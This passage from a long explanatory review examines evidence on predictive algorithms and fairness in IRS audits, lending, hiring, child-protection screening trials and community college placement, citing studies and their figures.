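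The two labels identify different errors. Credits depend heavily on children, and Black claimants more often listed a child who did not meet the rules (about 27% of returns, compared with 16% for others). Those rules suit some families poorly, since a person generally cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they live with and support the child. The largest sums of missing tax came from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and few of them were Black. The new label would therefore also shift scrutiny from low-income parents to people whose real incomes are higher than they reported.

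Predicting tax owed instead of overclaimed credits would not make audits equally accurate for everyone. If the IRS had known exactly who owed the most, it would have audited 0.74% of Black claimants. The model predicting tax owed would have audited too few, at 0.45%, while the model predicting overclaimed credits audited too many. Prediction errors therefore exaggerated the disparity in both cases.

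The alternative also costs more. An audit of a return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of EITC audits, which would make the average audit about ten times as expensive. In the simulation, each audit would find about $4,200 more than an audit chosen by predicted overclaims, but an agency with a fixed budget could do only about a tenth as many audits.

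### What the tax agency changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparity in May 2023. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the agency changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. It also began work on two new ways of choosing EITC audits and promised to publish the results.

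*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, says that a new scoring model largely replaced the old one for returns processed from 2024. One of the two pilots uses machine learning to find claimants who do not qualify for credits. It may be more accurate, but it predicts nearly the same thing as the old model. The other pilot, which began in August 2024, looks for false business expenses and is closer to the change that Elzayn and colleagues simulated.

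The IRS also cut the number of EITC audits it started by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024. A cut like this spares many Black taxpayers an audit without making selection fairer. If the 2014 rates of 3.00% and 1.04% both fell by 53%, the gap would shrink from 1.96 percentage points to 0.92, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to face an audit. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The agency planned to estimate the race of the people it had selected only after most audits had closed.

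The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found another problem with the IRS's data. The IRS counts an audit as having found an error if the taxpayer never replies. In *Tax Enforcement* (2024), GAO warned that because the IRS plans new audits from past results, it may select people who tend not to answer letters instead of people who broke the rules. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. GAO recommended counting these cases separately and five other changes. The IRS agreed to all six, but GAO still listed all of them as open after the IRS's latest updates, in January 2025.

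Since then the IRS has lost much of its capacity to carry out the more expensive audits. It lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025 (Williamson and Chen, 2026, *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*), and its audits collected $3.5 billion less that fiscal year (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). The rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*), which could push the agency back towards cheap audits of credit claims. Middle-income earners remain the least likely to face an audit (Hood, 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*).

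None of these figures shows whether the new models narrowed the racial gap. TIGTA expected preliminary results from the business-expense pilot in June 2025, and results from the other pilot about a year after it started. Rouse's 2026 summary in *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?* reports that Black taxpayers make up 21% of EITC claimants and 43% of EITC audits. Those shares follow from the 2014 audit rates, so they don't measure the newer models' effect.

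Hospitals and tax agencies could change what their algorithms predict using records they largely already have. Finding out whether disadvantaged people then received more help or faced fewer unwarranted audits would require records from after the change.

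## Studies that re-ran past lending and hiring decisions with richer data or deliberate exploration

Predictions about an applicant are less reliable when a lender or employer has little data on that person or on similar people. A lender may have twenty years of repayment records for one applicant and almost none for the next. An employer may have interviewed hundreds of statistics graduates but only a few people who started at a community college. Cautious lenders and employers turn away many of the applicants they know less about, so nobody learns whether those people would have repaid the loan or done well in the job, and the data stay scarce. Researchers have used past decisions to test whether it helps to find better data about these applicants, or to deliberately select some of them to learn how they perform.

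### How a noisy score shuts out good borrowers

A lender that knows a credit score is unreliable for some applicants will give it less weight and rely more on the average for similar people. If true risks and the score's errors both follow bell curves, the lender's best estimate is:

Estimated risk = average risk + reliability × (risk implied by the score − average risk)

Reliability = variance of true risk ÷ (variance of true risk + variance of the score's errors)

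Suppose the average applicant has a 10% risk of default, the lender accepts risks up to 6%, and two applicants have scores that imply a risk of 4%. If the first applicant's score has a reliability of 0.8, the lender estimates a risk of 5.2% and makes the loan. If the score's errors are typically 2.2 times as large for people like the second applicant, the reliability of that applicant's score is 0.45. The lender then estimates a risk of 7.3% and refuses the loan. This can happen even if the score is not biased against the second applicant's group. In a group whose average risk is below the cut-off, the same noise would help weak applicants get loans.

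The figure of 2.2 comes from *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), which estimated how much noisier a widely used American credit score was for minority mortgage applicants than for others. Blattner and Nelson linked the credit files of 50 million anonymised consumers to property records and marketing data on income and ethnicity. To judge rejected applicants, they checked whether those people had repaid other debts, such as car loans. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for richer ones.

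A badly designed formula could make credit scores less accurate for disadvantaged groups, for example if it fitted the majority's behaviour and ignored everyone else's. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training separate models for each group and by giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training. Neither change narrowed the accuracy gap much, even with machine learning and hundreds of facts from each credit file. About half of the gap came from differences in the files, such as short histories, few loans or past defaults. A poor person's file may also be thin because lenders rejected them earlier, so unequal access to credit in one decade can produce unequal scores in the next.

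In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups reduced the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people who had been rejected even though lending to them would have been worthwhile. The simulation assumes that better information exists, so it measures the effect of imprecise scores but doesn't show how to make them more precise.

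### Adding bank records to credit files

Bank accounts are one possible source of that information. They show income, spending and savings, whereas credit files mostly show how people have handled debt. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the American nonprofit FinRegLab, tested the value of bank account data in models that predicted who would default within a year. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded the study, which used the records of 424,546 people who had opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. Default mainly meant falling at least 90 days behind or having the lender write off the debt.

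The researchers built models with credit records alone and with bank records added. For each set of data they used both logistic regression, the traditional method for credit scoring, and a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. They then simulated a cautious lender that approves everyone with a predicted default risk of 3% or less, and weighted the results to resemble borrowers nationally. The last five columns show the percentage of each group that the lender would approve:

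| Model | AUC | Everyone | Income up to $51,000 | Income above $51,000 | Black and Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, credit records | 0.865 | 65.2 | 40.3 | 69.9 | 56.7 | 69.0 |
| Traditional, with bank records | 0.868 | 65.7 | 38.5 | 70.8 | 56.7 | 69.6 |
| Machine learning, credit records | 0.883 | 67.7 | 43.0 | 72.3 | 60.2 | 71.5 |
| Machine learning, with bank records | 0.885 | 68.2 | 42.0 | 73.1 | 60.7 | 71.9 |

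Using machine learning and bank records together raised overall approvals by three percentage points at the same cut-off, and most of the gain came from machine learning. The approval gap between Black and Hispanic applicants and White applicants narrowed from 12.3 points to 11.2, but the gap between lower- and higher-income applicants widened from 29.6 points to 31.1. Machine learning alone barely changed the income gap. Adding bank records widened it by reducing approvals for lower-income applicants and raising them for everyone else. Bank records probably count against many poorer applicants because they show low balances and overdrafts that a credit file omits.

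The reduction in the racial gap also depended on the risk cut-off. For a lender willing to accept a 7% risk, the combined model left the racial gap at about 7.4 points and widened the income gap from 22.2 to 24.1 points.

The combined model's lower approval rate may have spared some lower-income people loans they could not repay, which can bring debt collectors and a worse credit score. At the 3% cut-off, the traditional model using credit records approved 6.7% of lower-income people who went on to default, while the combined model approved 5.4%.

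### The people missing from the test

The study could not show whether bank data would help people with little or no credit history, who may have the most to gain from it. The company that supplied the bank records had matched them to credit files using a loan each person already had, so people who had never borrowed were not in the data. The researchers also dropped anyone without a credit score or without six months of regular activity in a main current account. Only about 2,000 people lacked a score under the most widely used formulas, and about 3,000 others had scores but no more than two credit accounts, which was too few in each group for reliable results. In addition, 87% of the sample had incomes above $51,000.

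The sample also included only people whom at least one lender had approved. This is the selective labels problem again, though it is milder than in a single bank's records because someone one lender rejected could appear as another lender's customer.

A model that used only bank records had an AUC of 0.80, well above chance but below every model that included credit data. Such a model could score people who have no credit file, and Zhao and Cochran estimate that 18 to 40 million American adults who lack a traditional score could benefit. They base that range on a total of about 50 million people, calculated from 2010 rates. They also cite a newer official estimate that only 32 million adults lacked a score in 2020, so the upper end looks too high. The AUC was measured on people who already had credit, so the model may be more or less accurate for people who have never borrowed.

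### Young business owners

Lenders to small businesses often rely on the owner's personal credit score, which tends to rise with age because older people have had more time to build a credit history. *Underwriting Based on Cash Flow Helps Younger Entrepreneurs Access Credit* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes a study of about 1.1 million applications to three online lenders. Average scores ranged from below 670 for owners under 30 to 720 for those over 70. Lenders approved older owners more often, yet default rates were similar across age groups. Measures from business bank accounts, such as revenue and the stability of balances, varied much less with age than credit scores did.

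The researchers compared a model based mainly on credit scores with one that added bank data. They summarised the effect on a group with a ratio:

Ratio = members whom the new model helps ÷ members whom it harms

For owners under 35 the ratio was 1.37, so the bank data helped 137 young owners for every 100 it harmed. For owners under 40 with low credit scores it was 2.08. *Sharpening the Focus* (Howell, Matsumoto and Cochran, 2025) explains that the method looks for the largest changes in predicted default risk when a lender switches models. An owner whose predicted risk falls from 30% to 20% can therefore count as helped even if no lender would accept a risk of 20%.

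In a related analysis of about 38,000 loans from two lenders, Howell and colleagues found a ratio of 3.6 for owners with credit scores below 700, and 7.6 if their firms were also less than five years old. One lender required a score of at least 600 and the other at least 660, so the data exclude owners with the worst credit records.

The study of young owners also looked at real decisions. Some owners had sent the same application to several lenders, so the researchers could compare the lenders' decisions on the same business. Lenders that relied heavily on bank data were 2.4 percentage points more likely to approve an owner under 40, an increase of 12% relative to the average approval rate. Most of this difference came from owners with low scores. The gain is modest and young owners are not necessarily poor, so this is weak evidence about the gap between richer and poorer people.

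### When a more flexible model widens a gap

Better predictions can increase approvals for every group and still leave one group worse off. Suppose an older model gives every borrower in a pool a 5% risk of default, and a more flexible model splits them into borrowers with a 3% risk and borrowers with a 7% risk. A lender that approves anyone below 8% still approves them all but now charges the riskier ones more. If 60% of White borrowers and 40% of Black borrowers are in the safer group, the average predicted risk becomes 4.6% for White borrowers and 5.4% for Black borrowers. Black borrowers then pay a higher interest rate on average than White borrowers, whereas both groups paid the same rate under the older model.

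Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, found that machine learning slightly raised acceptance rates for all groups in American mortgage data, with the largest gains for Black borrowers. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than White borrowers to see their predicted risk fall substantially, so the differences in interest rates between groups grew. Fuster and colleagues write that a flexible model can have such effects by finding real relationships that a simple formula misses, or by inferring a borrower's race from other facts even though the lender has left race out of the data.

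Other researchers have reached different conclusions. In their survey of earlier work, Zhao and Cochran describe a 2024 study by Albanesi and Vamossy in which machine learning gave more favourable risk estimates to young, low-income and, in most cases, minority borrowers than a commercial credit score did. These results are partly compatible, because Albanesi and Vamossy looked at risk estimates, while the most troubling finding in *Predictably Unequal?* concerns prices. Zhao and Cochran's own simulations covered only approvals, so the smaller racial gap in their table could coexist with a larger gap in what people pay.

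### Whether more credit helps the borrower

*The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* notes that economists have long hypothesised that credit helps children rise above their parents' position by letting families borrow for education or a home. None of these lending studies tracked whether borrowers' incomes or wealth rose.

The closest evidence on whether the loans helped the owners is data on whether their businesses survived. According to NBER, the survival data confirmed that lenders using bank data were not simply taking excessive risks when they approved more young owners. The data don't show that these owners did better than they would have without a loan.

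The loan terms give some reason for caution about whether the loans helped borrowers. The loans that Howell and colleagues studied had an average interest rate of 16%, and 17% of them ended in default or serious arrears. Owners had to guarantee the debt personally, so they could lose their own savings if the business failed. A loan to cover a late invoice may save a sound company, but the same loan adds to the owner's losses if the company is failing. A model that predicts repayment can help lenders distinguish sound companies from failing ones, but a borrower who repays has not necessarily gained from the loan.

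### Hiring with a bonus for uncertainty

When better data are not available, an algorithm can gather some by deliberately choosing some unfamiliar candidates and learning from the results. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this approach on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

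Most hiring algorithms learn from labelled past cases, an approach called supervised learning, and pick the candidates with the highest predictions. This favours people who resemble earlier successes. The alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction:

Score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity

Unfamiliarity is greater for candidates who differ from the average, especially in traits that rarely vary in the past data. For a single trait, with x for the candidate's value and x̄ for the average, it is:

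Unfamiliarity = |x − x̄| ÷ √(sum of squared differences from x̄ in the past data)

Suppose the company has records of 2,000 interviews, only 100 of them with people who had attended community college. Candidate A, who did not attend one, has a 12% predicted chance of being hired, and Candidate B, who did, has an 8% chance. Ordinary supervised learning would rank A higher. With the bonus, A's score is 12 + 1 = 13 and B's is 8 + 19 = 27, so B gets the interview.

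The algorithm then updates its records. After another 300 interviews with people like B, the bonuses are about 2 points for A and 9 for B. If those people did badly and B's predicted chance has dropped to 3%, A leads 14 to 12. If they did well and B's chance has risen to 12%, B leads 21 to 14. The bonus gives people with unusual backgrounds a chance to prove themselves, but it shrinks as evidence accumulates. The real algorithm did this with many traits at once.

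### What the hiring algorithms would have done

Li and colleagues trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then let them choose among those from 2018 and early 2019. The algorithms updated after every 100 applicants, and each had to select as many people as the recruiters had. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants.

| Who selects the interviewees | Interviewees who end up hired | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees |
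|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Ordinary supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Algorithm with the uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both algorithms found many more successful candidates than the recruiters did, but ordinary supervised learning cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews by more than half. The algorithm with an exploration bonus more than doubled that share relative to the recruiters' choices, but produced an estimated five fewer hires per 100 interviews than ordinary learning. Nobody had instructed it to increase diversity. It used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, but a version without them still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

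These percentages describe who would get an interview, and the racial mix of those eventually hired could differ. The jobs also required a bachelor's degree, and most applicants had a master's. The bonus could open well-paid careers to members of disadvantaged groups, but this experiment provides little evidence about people without degrees.

### Judging people whom nobody interviewed

The algorithms often chose applicants whom the recruiters had rejected. Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways.

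The researchers began with applicants who had been interviewed, and used a model of recruiters' past choices to estimate how strongly recruiters would have favoured each one. When the recruiter model and the algorithm with the bonus each picked half of this group, their picks often differed. The company hired 17% of the people picked only by the algorithm, compared with 6% of those picked only by the recruiter model. This comparison uses real outcomes, but it would miss any skill recruiters had in rejecting bad candidates before the interview.

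The hiring rates in the table are estimates for all applicants, including those who weren't interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in five applicants with a particular kind of résumé, each interviewee counts five times, to represent the other four as well. This method works only if interviewed and rejected applicants with similar résumés were equally good. That is plausible here because recruiters hadn't met the applicants at this stage and saw little that the researchers did not.

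The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check whether recruiters spotted hidden weaknesses by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. The strict recruiters' interviewees were no better, which suggests that recruiters did not spot such weaknesses. The researchers also studied borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. Those whom the algorithm with the bonus scored highly were more likely to be hired, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic, than those with low scores.

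The algorithms do better than the recruiters under all three methods, which is more convincing than a result from any one of them. But all three use the company's own hiring decisions as the measure of success, and the managers who make those decisions may be biased too. For a small number of employees with later records, the algorithms' scores seemed to match job ratings and promotions better than the recruiters' preferences did, though this evidence is noisy. The algorithms could also learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed, so they might learn faster in live use.

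Li and colleagues suggest using the same approach in lending, where failed experiments would do more harm. An unsuccessful interview wastes a few hours, but an unsuccessful loan costs the lender money and can leave the borrower in debt with a damaged credit record. A lender that wanted to learn about people with thin credit files would therefore need to start by lending them sums they could afford to lose.

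## Randomised trials of risk scores in child protection

The re-analyses of lending and hiring assumed that lenders and recruiters would follow the new model's recommendations. In practice, staff can overrule, misread or ignore a score, and a randomised trial measures the result of using the score under those conditions. At least three American counties have run such trials in child protection, where staff used a risk score to help decide which families needed attention.

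### Choosing which families to investigate

More than seven million American children a year come into contact with child-protection agencies through reports of suspected abuse or neglect, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). Staff decide which reports to close and which to pass to an investigator. They know what the caller alleged and can look up the family's past dealings with the agency, but they have little time. In a Colorado county that tested a risk score, three-quarters of staff discussions of reports took less than 15 minutes.

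Both kinds of mistake can add to inequality. If staff close a report about a child in danger, the child may be badly hurt or killed, and children from poor families are more likely to be maltreated. If staff investigate a safe family, they put it through an intrusive and sometimes traumatic process that poor and Black families already experience more often than others. A score could narrow one of these gaps while widening the other, for example if it protected more poor children but led to many needless visits to poor homes.

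### A trial in Colorado

The trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The county is richer than the national average, and about 92% of its residents are White.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. The model was trained on about 500,000 Colorado records from 2010 to 2014. It used several hundred facts, but most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection. It did not use race, ethnicity or the new allegation. The chance of removal was less than 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at a score of 20.

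Teams, usually of four to six people, made the decisions. After hearing the allegation, a team member looked up the family on a screen that displayed each child's score, with the highest most prominent. For families in the control group, the screen showed no score. Managers encouraged the teams to consult the tool but did not require them to, and the teams' notes recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available. If a family was reported again, it stayed in its original group.

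The researchers used hospital records from across the state to test whether children became safer. Child-protection records would have been a weaker test because a score can change how often staff remove children without making any child safer. Before seeing the results, the researchers chose six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment. They counted visits starting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a child seeing a doctor.

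The trial's implementing partner, the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology, has worked with counties on such tools and supplied the scores and the random assignments. For a small part of the sample, a coding error by the centre made the chance of being assigned to the tool depend on the number of siblings, and the researchers adjusted for this. The main outcome was independent of the tool's developers because it came from hospital records they had no access to.

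### What happened to the children

The table shows how visits changed when staff could see the score. The intervals are approximate and follow from the trial's standard errors:

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54 | −13% | −28% to +3% |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | −43% to +2% |
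| Avoidable emergency visit | 14 | −12% | −36% to +13% |
| Substance use or exposure | 8 | −44% | −88% to +2% |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | −82% to +12% |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | −71% to +40% |

All six estimates point towards less harm, but each interval includes no change. The researchers therefore averaged the six measures into a single harm index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from almost zero to 0.10. Children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, a difference about nine times as large as the fall.

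The score seemed to have its largest effect on the children who suffered most. About 1.5% of children without the score ended up in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with 0.6% of those with it, a difference of about 20 children. The interval for the relative reduction runs from about 18% to nearly 100%.

These results are encouraging but not firm. The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not the index that combined them or the comparison of the worst 1%. A simple count of the children's relevant hospital visits fell by 13%, which was only marginally significant. However, the score did not significantly change how often families used hospitals overall, so parents avoiding doctors probably does not explain the fall in harm.

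### Gaps in harm and in investigation

Without the score, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children whose families received food stamps, the trial's marker of low income. These gaps were an estimated 50–80% smaller with the score, but the reductions were not statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the analysis had found the reductions highly significant when tested together, but the researchers later traced that result to a software problem.

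They also asked what someone should conclude from the data if they started with no view, treating any change in a gap from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase as equally likely. On that basis they could mostly rule out wider gaps by ethnicity, sex or income, but they did not draw that conclusion about race.

Investigation rates changed most for Black children with low scores. Without the score, staff were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children in the lower half of the risk range than other children in that range. With it, they investigated both groups at similar rates. Across all risk levels, the score reduced investigations of Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, but this estimate is imprecise.

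Only 170 of the children were Black, and the smallest group in the comparison had 23. With 23 unrelated children, an investigation rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The true margin is larger because siblings tend to get the same decision. The trial supports the claim that the score reduced needless investigations of Black children, but it included too few of them to show by how much. The researchers detected no rise in harm, but the sample was also too small to establish that investigating these children less often was safe.

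### How the same number of investigations could protect more children

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had the tool, and the rate at each score was also nearly the same with and without it. The fall in harm therefore did not come from staff investigating more of the children with high scores.

Staff who saw the scores seem to have chosen different children to investigate among those with similar scores. Suppose 100 children have a score of 20 and a team investigates 30 of them. If it picks a different 30, the investigation rate stays the same, but more of the children in danger may get a visit. In the trial, children with a score of 20 whom staff did not investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff could not see the score, and about 0.1 above when they could. That difference falls just short of the usual standard of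 statistical significance.

Findings from the investigations support the same conclusion. Investigators, who did not normally see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the screening team had used the tool, compared with 6% when it had not.

The researchers attribute this to the score and the staff having different information. The score summarised years of records that a team would otherwise have to piece together in a few minutes, so the team could give more attention to the new allegation, which the model did not use. For example, a high score might reflect old reports about a parent's drug use, while the caller describes a new partner who hits the child. Only the team can judge whether the new allegation matters more than the old reports.

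The teams' notes fit this account. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings or custody (up 4.1 percentage points) and used words that separate past from present, such as "new" and "prior" (up 4.3 points). The benefit also came almost entirely from complicated cases. The harm index was about 0.10 lower with the score in cases where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, and it did not change in other cases.

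Word counts are indirect evidence of what people were thinking, and the researchers could not rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any score prompts staff to consider the family's history. Still, the bail study also fits the idea that people add most when they have information the model does not use. The few judges in that study who improved on the algorithm gave more weight to facts it had left out.

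### If the score had decided alone

State law requires staff to investigate some allegations regardless of the family's history, and to have evidence beyond a score before investigating others. The county therefore could not test a system in which the score alone decided which cases to investigate. Instead, the researchers used the control group to estimate what such a system would do, by ranking the children by score and assuming that the agency would investigate the top 30%.

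Where the staff's decision matched the ranking, the outcome was already known. Where staff had investigated a child whom the ranking would not have selected, the researchers assumed that not investigating would have done no harm, an assumption that favours the algorithm. For children whom only the ranking would have selected, the researchers tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps.

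Even with that favourable assumption, the estimated outcomes of following the score alone were no better than those of staff who used the score, unless an investigation helps far more than seems realistic. The difference was too small to be statistically clear. The effect on equity was clearer. Following the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without any tool, and there was no sign that these extra investigations would have reduced harm more than staff using the score did.

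The agency had deliberately left current concerns out of the model used in this comparison, partly so that staff would keep using their own judgement. A model that also used the text of the allegation might do better alone, but staff would then have less to add.

### A different response in Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a trial of similar size in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Unlike the Colorado teams, they responded mainly to the highest scores:

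| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | 4,681 children, 17 months | 4,752 child referrals, 14 months |
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny |
| Response to high scores | No increase in investigations | More foster-care placements and services |
| Main sign of benefit | Less harm in hospital records | Fewer later maltreatment referrals |
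| Racial gaps | Fewer investigations of low-scored Black children; harm gaps smaller but imprecise | No evidence of widening |

The two results concern different decisions, so they are not as contradictory as they look. A Colorado team could only decide whether to open an investigation, and the law or the family's situation often determined that decision. The agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest scores within the previous year, so another investigation might have added little. A supervisor deciding how closely to look at a case has more ways to act on a high score, including offering services to the family.

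The Colorado trial could also have missed a rise in placements. Only 2% of children there entered foster care during the trial, so the trial had about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change.

Working arrangements may have mattered too. Colorado's teams had to agree unanimously, so anyone who doubted the score could object. Larger teams there showed greater gains in equity on some measures, although team size was not randomly assigned.

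A third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, provides some direct evidence of how staff talk about scores. Eiermann and colleagues, none of whom had helped to develop the tool, analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings that covered 207 reports, only some of which had a score. The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, saying that it gave too much weight to old records or missed the context. In the transcripts, staff changed a decision because of a high score only twice.

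The attention to extreme scores resembles the response in Northampton, and the reluctance to change decisions resembles Colorado's flat investigation rates. But transcripts capture only the changes that people announce. If a score led a team to ask a better question about the allegation, the transcript would not show the score's influence, and that is how the tool is thought to have worked in the Colorado trial. Eiermann and colleagues describe the measured effects of the wider Douglas County trial as unexpectedly modest. The trial's design may have contributed, because scores were assigned to meetings instead of households. A family reported twice could therefore move from one group to the other, which makes the groups more alike.

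### What "no evidence of widening" can rule out

A trial can fail to find a wider racial gap because the gap did not widen or because the trial had too few cases to detect a change. In both counties, detecting a change depends on the number of Black children in the trial and, for placements, on the small number of children the agency removes.

A trial of Northampton's size could miss a widening racial gap in foster care placements. Suppose 15% of the 4,752 referrals concerned Black children and 4% of all referrals led to foster care. With half of each group assigned to the score, the trial would estimate the change in the gap with a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. If the score raised the placement rate for Black children from 4% to 6% and left everyone else's unchanged, the trial would fail to detect the change about three times in four. Researchers would then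 report "no evidence" of a wider gap, even though Black children had become 50% more likely to enter foster care.

Northampton's result is therefore good evidence against a very large increase in racial inequality, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. It also does not cover income, so the Colorado trial's imprecise estimates are the main randomised evidence on the gap between richer and poorer families.

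### Removal as a label

Agencies would like to predict serious abuse, but they observe it only when someone discovers it, so they predict a recorded event instead. Allegheny County's screening tool, which preceded these trials, at first predicted both removal from home and another report about the same child. The county later kept only removal because a high predicted chance of another report could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*).

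Removal is a more serious event, but it is also a decision by the agency whose judgement the tool is meant to improve. In their study of the Allegheny tool, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) cite an estimate that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for maltreatment. With a disparity of that size, an agency that removes 20% of White children at some level of danger would remove 31% of Black children in equal danger. A model that predicted removal perfectly would score those Black children higher, just as the hospital tool scored patients by how much the system spent on them. Leaving race out of the model would not fully solve this, because records of past investigations and removals reflect the same decisions.

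The Colorado hospital records show that control-group children with higher scores later had more maltreatment-related visits in every racial, ethnic and income group. The score therefore reflected real danger as well as the agency's habits. But a score of 15 may still mean different levels of danger for Black and White children, and the sample had too few Black children to tell.

A biased label would also change the interpretation of the Colorado result on race. If past decisions inflated Black children's scores, Black children with low scores were probably safer than other children with the same scores. Investigating them far more often would then have been even less justified than the 60-point gap suggests, so a flawed score could still have corrected a larger disparity in human decisions.

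### Whether more removals are a benefit

Critics object to any use of agency decisions as evidence of danger. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), an American advocacy group, shares Eubanks's objection that poverty is mistaken for neglect in the data, and uses her phrase "poverty profiling". About three-quarters of the reports in the Colorado trial included an allegation of neglect. A family without money for childcare or heating may be reported for neglect repeatedly, and a model trained on such reports will give the next one a higher score.

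NCCPR also complains of very high rates of false positives. Even among children with the top score in Colorado, 52% were expected to stay out of foster care over the following two years. That is a reason not to remove children based on a score, but a weaker reason not to use scores to decide which families to visit, since agencies investigate many more families than they separate.

The objection is stronger for Northampton, where the score led to more placements. Removal separates a child from parents, siblings and often a school, so an increase is a benefit only if the extra children would have fared worse at home. The fall in later referrals is consistent with that, but a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the report, so referrals might fall even if the child is no better off. In Colorado, repeat referrals barely changed while hospital records suggested less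 harm, which is another reason to treat referrals as a noisy measure of safety.

*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, an earlier paper by Baron and Max Gross, studied the causal effects of foster care and found lasting benefits. But those benefits were an average for one group of children, and the additional children whom a score sends into care may not benefit too. The services that Northampton's supervisors gave to high-scored families raise less concern, because help with housing, treatment or childcare can reduce danger without separating families. To measure the effects of services and placement separately, a trial would have to vary them independently and follow the children's health and schooling in both settings.

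## Randomised trials in education and health care

Trials in education have tested software that alerts advisers to struggling students, an arrangement like the one in child protection. They have also tested a formula that directly decides which courses a student may take. Health trials have used predictions to choose whom to train or telephone, and to examine patients without a specialist.

### A formula for placing college students

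American community colleges admit almost anyone who has finished high school, then decide whether each new student is ready for college-level maths and English. Those they consider unready must first take remedial courses, which cost tuition but do not count towards a degree. Colleges have usually based this decision on a short test before the first term.

*A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) tested an alternative on 12,526 students at seven community colleges in New York State. For each college and subject, a model based on earlier students' records predicted whether a student would get a C or better in the first college-level course. The predictors included the test score, high school grades, years since leaving school and type of diploma, but not race or sex. The model was a simple regression because the colleges' placement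 software could not run anything more complicated.

The test score alone was a weak predictor of who passed, typically explaining less than 1% of the variation in English and about 10% in maths. High school grades usually explained another 10% in each subject.

Teaching staff chose the cut-off for the college-level course, and generally picked one that would keep pass rates unchanged. In a made-up example the researchers gave them, a college admitted 40% of students to college-level English, and 60% of those passed. With the formula and a cut-off of 45%, it could admit 75% of students and still expect 60% of them to pass. This is possible when a test turns away many students who are as likely to pass as those it admits.

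The researchers then assigned each new student by chance to the test or the formula, without telling students or teachers which method had applied. The table shows the results for the first term:

| | Maths, test alone | Maths, change with formula | English, test alone | English, change with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level course | 37.6% | +6.6 points | 49.2% | +32.2 points |
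| Enrolled in it | 28.0% | +2.6 points | 47.1% | +13.6 points |
| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 points | 29.2% | +7.0 points |

Students placed by the formula attempted almost a third fewer remedial credits. They passed 63% of the college credits they attempted, compared with 64% in the other group, so the extra admissions did not noticeably lower standards. Students saved an average of about $150 in tuition, while colleges spent about $140 more per student to set up and run the system.

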